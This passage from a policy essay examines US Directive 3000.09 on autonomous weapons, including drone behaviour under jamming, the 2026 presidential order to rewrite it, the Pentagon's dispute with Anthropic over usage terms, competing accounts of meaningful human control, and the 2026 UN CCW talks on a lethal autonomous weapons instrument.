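| Protection against tampering and hacking | Both | Both |

The 2023 glossary comes closest to stating the dilemma. It defines minimising failure as making unintended engagements tolerably rare and limited while the weapon still does its job, not as reducing the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets." This clarification, which was absent from the 2012 version, is sensible, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. The Pentagon has a numerical limit for premature nuclear detonations but leaves officials to set the thresholds for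 autonomous weapons.

"Appropriate" is just as vague. Neither version of the directive defines it or sets a test for urgent military need, so both the standard and the waiver can be interpreted broadly. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, considered the added design constraints and review requirements improvements but objected to the new definitions and to ambiguity in key terms.

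The Pentagon defends leaving "appropriate" undefined by saying that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. This is a good argument against one fixed rule, because a ship's crew under missile attack cannot deliberate over each shot, while the operator of a drone circling a town often can. It is a weaker argument for leaving the word undefined, since the Pentagon could set different minimum levels for different settings. Without these minimums, outsiders cannot easily tell whether reviewers have applied the standard or simply approved what a military service wanted.

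### When an enemy jams the link

If an enemy jams the radio link between an armed drone and its operator, what the drone may do next depends on its category and on what the operator did before the link failed. Both versions of the directive list jamming as a possible cause of failure, so designers must plan for it.

If the operator of a semi-autonomous drone had already selected a particular tank, the drone can continue and home in on it. Otherwise, it must not attack. An instruction to attack any tank of a certain model is not enough, because the 2023 version specifies that a type of target does not count as a selected group. The directive does not prescribe whether the drone should then circle, fly home or crash.

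The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version drops this requirement, but that does not give semi-autonomous drones permission to choose their own targets. A drone designed to do so once the link fails has an autonomous mode, and therefore needs the senior reviews unless another exemption or a waiver applies. The 2012 rules also allowed such a drone with senior approval, so the change is smaller than it looks.

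Once approved and activated, an autonomous drone can keep selecting and attacking targets without a communications link, even under jamming, as long as it stays within its commander's limits on time and area. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop, because the jamming prevents it from receiving operator input.

The directive is less clear about supervised autonomous weapons. By definition, an operator must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive does not specify what the weapon should do if jamming removes that ability. The most natural reading is that a weapon designed to keep firing without its operator's supervision should not qualify for the exemptions for supervised weapons. This has mattered more since 2023, because those exemptions now cover networked defences and uncrewed vessels whose operators may be far away.

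Suppose 20 drones lose their links before the operators have selected any targets, and each drone has found one object. If all 20 hold fire, they hit nothing by mistake but may miss 20 enemy targets. If all 20 attack without an operator and are right 80% of the time, they strike 16 enemy targets and 4 wrong ones. Attacking is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is less than four times as bad as a missed target. An enemy who knows that the drones will hold fire can protect itself with a jammer. If it knows that they will attack, it can set out decoys or move close to civilians.

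The US Air Force faced a similar choice with its nuclear bombers during the Cold War. Under a procedure first called "fail safe", they flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. A bomber that received no order therefore didn't attack, as is the case for a semi-autonomous drone that loses contact with no target selected. This made it less certain that bombers would "always" attack when ordered, but the Air Force could accept that partly because a bomber could land and fly again, and because the country also had missiles and pre-delegated authority. The missing message was also different, because the bomber crew was waiting for permission to attack, whereas the drone often has permission already and lacks an identified target.

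Jamming is a strong practical argument for more autonomy. The former official in War on the Rocks wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. But overcoming jamming does not always require an autonomous weapon. If the link fails in the last stretch of an attack, software can guide the drone to a target its pilot has already chosen, and the directive treats such a drone as semi-autonomous. The choice is harder only when the link fails before anyone has chosen a target.

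### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum did not cancel the existing directive, so the January 2023 version is probably still in force.

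The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing, but also for rapid deployment and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. The memorandum leaves the wording on human judgment to the Pentagon, so it does not show whether those fears are justified.

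The effect of existing rules also depends on whether people follow them. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The 2023 directive relies partly on such guidelines because it requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy.

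### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had meanwhile decided that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its AI in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with actions against the company that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes as coercive and unprecedented.

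Part of the disagreement was about definitions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon official, argue that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant something different by "fully autonomous weapons" than the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's category includes supervised weapons such as Patriot in automatic mode, which few people would call fully autonomous.

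A shared definition would not have ended the dispute, though. The directive permits even fully autonomous weapons if they pass review, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the Pentagon sets for itself. The directive is also a department policy, not a statute, so officials can waive or rewrite its restrictions. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore cannot count on them.

OpenAI chose a different approach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called "human responsibility for the use of force" one of the company's most important safety principles. But a person can be responsible for the use of force without approving each attack. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source who doubted that OpenAI's classifiers, software that screens how people use its models, could confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to strike. Altman reportedly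 told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions. Transformer adds that the AI companies do not oppose autonomous weapons altogether but think the weapons are not ready yet.

The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position on control. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on. In the dilemma's terms, this is positive control applied to suppliers. Commanders have good reason to want it, since people could die if a supplier cut off a system during a battle. But it also removes a "never" measure held by people outside the chain of command, so more depends on the Pentagon's own reviews.

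Experts also disagree about how far the directive should reach. It covers only weapons, and Horowitz and Kahn say this excludes software that recommends targets, because humans decide whether to act on the recommendations. CSIS proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The case for a wider definition is strongest where automation bias is likely. If an operator approves a computer's list of targets without examining it, the weapon that strikes them still counts as semi-autonomous, even though the computer has in effect chosen the targets.

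### Congress and the proposed command

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put parts of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, completed on 10 June, would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and write the existing reviews into statute. Under the bill, the phrase would require weapons to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an engagement, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record how they selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses and prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

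The draft could change the answer in the jamming case. Read strictly, its duty to allow supervision and intervention would rule out a drone that keeps choosing targets after its link fails. A looser reading might allow such a drone if a timer ends its mission. The committee probably did not intend a broad ban, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. In mid-October Horowitz and Kahn still described the bill as a draft and criticised its rules as too detailed.

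On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not pass legislation.

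The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Many of these need not be autonomous, but any that are would still fall under the directive. Combatant commanders must use these autonomous weapons in the way reviewers approved and may not modify them to escape the limits of an exemption. The new command would also have "service-like authorities", so it might help develop weapons that it later uses. Special Operations Command already does both, and the directive makes it responsible for testing its own weapons as well as using them properly.

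## Meaningful human control in the United Nations talks

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American military. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Many parties want a sixth protocol requiring "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block it.

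The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. In a paper of April 2013, Article 36 asked what that meant and called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. The CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and delegates soon adopted the phrase. Its vagueness helped, since hardly anyone would argue against meaningful control. Article 36 included the word "meaningful" because it did not think that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, has control in any substantive sense.

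### Three accounts of control

In 2013 Article 36 set conditions mainly for the people involved in an attack. They must have adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, and the attack's likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible must answer for its outcome. By 2016 the group had added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that humans should be able to intervene in time.

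Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were warier of a strict standard because it might rule out ordinary weapons that nobody had considered uncontrolled. Their primer *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) proposes that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, and that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Design, testing and training should also give them effective control. None of this requires a person to approve each target or be able to recall the weapon after launch.

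*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person at a console. It draws on theories of free will in which people control their actions if whatever produces those actions responds to reasons. The first condition, "tracking", requires that the system can respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use can understand its capabilities and recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

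Suppose an operator approves a shot at what appears to be an incoming missile but is actually a friendly aircraft, as happened with the Tornado in 2003. By Article 36's standard, she lacks meaningful control because, although she took a positive action, her information was wrong and the technology was unreliable.

This case is harder to judge by Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. The operator made a conscious decision to fire, and firing in self-defence at an apparent missile was probably lawful given what she knew. She still lacked control, because her training had not covered a weakness that testing had already revealed.

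Tracking also fails, because Patriot's criteria were so broad that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could match them. A single error alone would not prove that a system cannot respond to the facts. Tracing is harder to judge, because the operator did not know about the weakness but people who had seen the test results did. Someone far from the battery may therefore have met the condition.

The accounts would lead to different conclusions if the Army had tested and trained well and the false track came from a fault that nobody could have foreseen. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions would then be met, and perhaps the tracking condition too, but Article 36's demand for accurate information, read literally, would not be. That reading is too strict, because soldiers with rifles also misidentify people, and if every honest mistake showed a lack of control, nobody would ever control a weapon.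 A more useful test is whether the operator had a real chance of discovering the error, which takes time, a second source of information and enough training to doubt what the screen shows. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado had too little of all three, so they did not have meaningful control on this test either.

### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

In a 2018 working paper for the CCW, the United States argued that controlling a machine differs from exercising judgment about force. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving each strike it recommends. A commander who fires a homing missile may exercise a great deal of judgment even though nobody can steer it afterwards. On this view, the aim is for the weapon to do what its commander intended, and automation sometimes achieves that better than manual control.

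The American point about reflexive approval is sound, and Article 36 had already made it. Critics object that judgment can be over before launch, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect the outcome. A commander who carefully decides to release a weapon for twelve hours has exercised judgment, but she may be unable to do anything when a column of refugees enters the area. The directive weakens the standard further by leaving "appropriate" undefined.

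The Netherlands, which chaired the CCW's expert group from 2024, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its drafts as a compromise. The phrase included the noun each side preferred, but "context-appropriate" is no more precise than "appropriate".

### Which side the proposed rules serve

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area the weapons operate, and on the situations in which commanders use them. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for similar bans.

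These rules mostly serve the "never" side of the dilemma, because they ban weapons or restrict their use. None of them requires a state to ensure that a weapon works when ordered.

Limits on time and area may improve accuracy less than expected. In an invented example, a weapon patrols an area where 50 civilian trucks pass each hour, and it mistakes 1% of them for military vehicles. It also destroys four enemy vehicles an hour. In four hours it makes 2 wrong strikes and 16 right ones. A one-hour limit cuts these to 0.5 and 4, but there are still eight right strikes for each wrong one. If the commander chooses an area with only five civilian trucks an hour, there are 80 right strikes for each wrong one. The choice of place therefore matters more than the size of the area or the length of the patrol. But a commander can choose well only if she knows what is there, and the better argument for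 a time limit is that her knowledge goes out of date.

The ban on targeting people fits the dilemma less well. It would prevent some mistakes, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is surrendering or that a man carrying a rifle is a farmer. But it would also forbid accurate, properly authorised attacks on enemy infantry. Many supporters want that result because they think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if it chooses the right one. This moral objection has no counterpart in the always/never dilemma, which rests on the assumption that some uses of the weapon are proper.

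The military case for "always" rests on the problems of speed and jamming, and on the fear that a state that accepts limits will lose to one that ignores them.

Supporters of regulation reply that human control makes weapons more effective. Troops cannot advance safely into an area where an unpredictable weapon is still searching for targets, and every strike on the wrong target wastes ammunition. The Patriot record partly supports this argument, because the batteries lost their authority to fire after the second shootdown.

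This reply is strongest for predictability and training, but it does not help when the human causes the delay. Even then, the proposed rules would probably weaken armies less than opponents of the rules fear. Most missile defences could remain in use because they fire at objects, usually over a small area. A drone that hunts tanks in places away from civilians might also be acceptable. The greatest military disadvantage would come from limits on autonomous drones that attack infantry, especially for an army short of soldiers.

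### Human control of nuclear launch

Several nuclear powers have already promised human control over the use of their nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official invited China and Russia to do the same. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable pledge by then.

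These are political statements that no court or inspector can enforce, and they rule out less than they seem to. They permit pre-delegation, because a general with launch authority is still a human decision-maker. A president who ordered a launch after a false warning would also have kept the promise of a human decision, just as the operator who approved a false target was a human in the loop.

Agreement was easier in the nuclear case because the pledge does little to compromise the "always" requirement for these states. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike does not need to retaliate within seconds, so it can wait for a person to decide. Each nuclear power is also safer if its rivals keep humans in charge, since one machine's error could destroy both countries. Finally, the pledges largely match what the governments say they already do.

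Conventional weapons differ on each of these points. Waiting for a person to decide can mean losing a ship or wasting a drone's attack. An error by one state seldom threatens another's existence, so rivals have less reason to restrain each other. A nuclear pledge also concerns a single order that a leader may never give, whereas a rule for conventional weapons would apply to thousands of engagements, many carried out by weapons that governments are now buying.

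### The experts' text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked a group of government experts to draw up the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but doubted that its definition of these weapons had settled much.

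The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. That requirement would have excluded, in Sari's example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari thinks it may be much broader. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it, so nobody can say in advance which combination will form the weapon.

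The definition depends on what a system can do, so it could include Patriot even when the crew has chosen manual mode. It could also exclude a system with no autonomous mode whose operator approves every target without checking it, because a human has intervened. The American directive has the same gap. Closing it would require a rule about the quality of the intervention, which the word "meaningful" was supposed to provide.

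Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened widely supported provisions during the final session. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complains more mildly that the report understates the progress made, but considers it good enough to start negotiations.

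Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate from the experts' text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. But these states had endorsed versions that circulated between May 2025 and the start of the last session, before the final changes.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

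The experts' mandate was ending, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule that would end in 2028.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no.

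The 163 states that voted yes may not all want binding law, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have expressed support for a binding instrument at some point, so at least 33 of the states that voted yes are not on its list. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign coalition's own, lower count from the middle of the conference week.

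The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate then weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included a mandate to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

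The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding or what it will contain, and any state can still veto the result.

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States also resisted a binding mandate, and both countries had earlier made clear they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Løvold blames both countries, but by his account Russia forced the last and most damaging cuts.

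European states disagreed mainly over how much to demand. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the proposal for a one-year negotiation, and Norway asked for a strong mandate covering prohibitions and regulations. Since 2022, France and Germany have favoured a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Switzerland presided over the conference, and its foreign ministry welcomed the result as a "significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

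The ICRC had wanted more. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called in August for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), and during the conference the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Campaigners were angrier, and in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that it could be seen less favourably.

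The evidence better supports the campaigners' reading. The parties already had a set of elements for an instrument, and their new mandate is to develop an instrument, but the mandate does not settle the main disagreement. It does at least set a date and keep the United States and Russia in the talks.

### A treaty outside the CCW

The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) says in its title, "We must take the issue elsewhere." Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so after disappointing results in the CCW, concluding their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

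Negotiating elsewhere would remove the veto, but the states whose weapons matter most would probably not join the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine or cluster munition treaties. A treaty without them could still bind many buyers of autonomous weapons and make the weapons less acceptable, as the mine ban did to some extent even among countries that stayed out. But states that have accepted a "never" rule can withdraw when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they wanted mines available against a Russian invasion.
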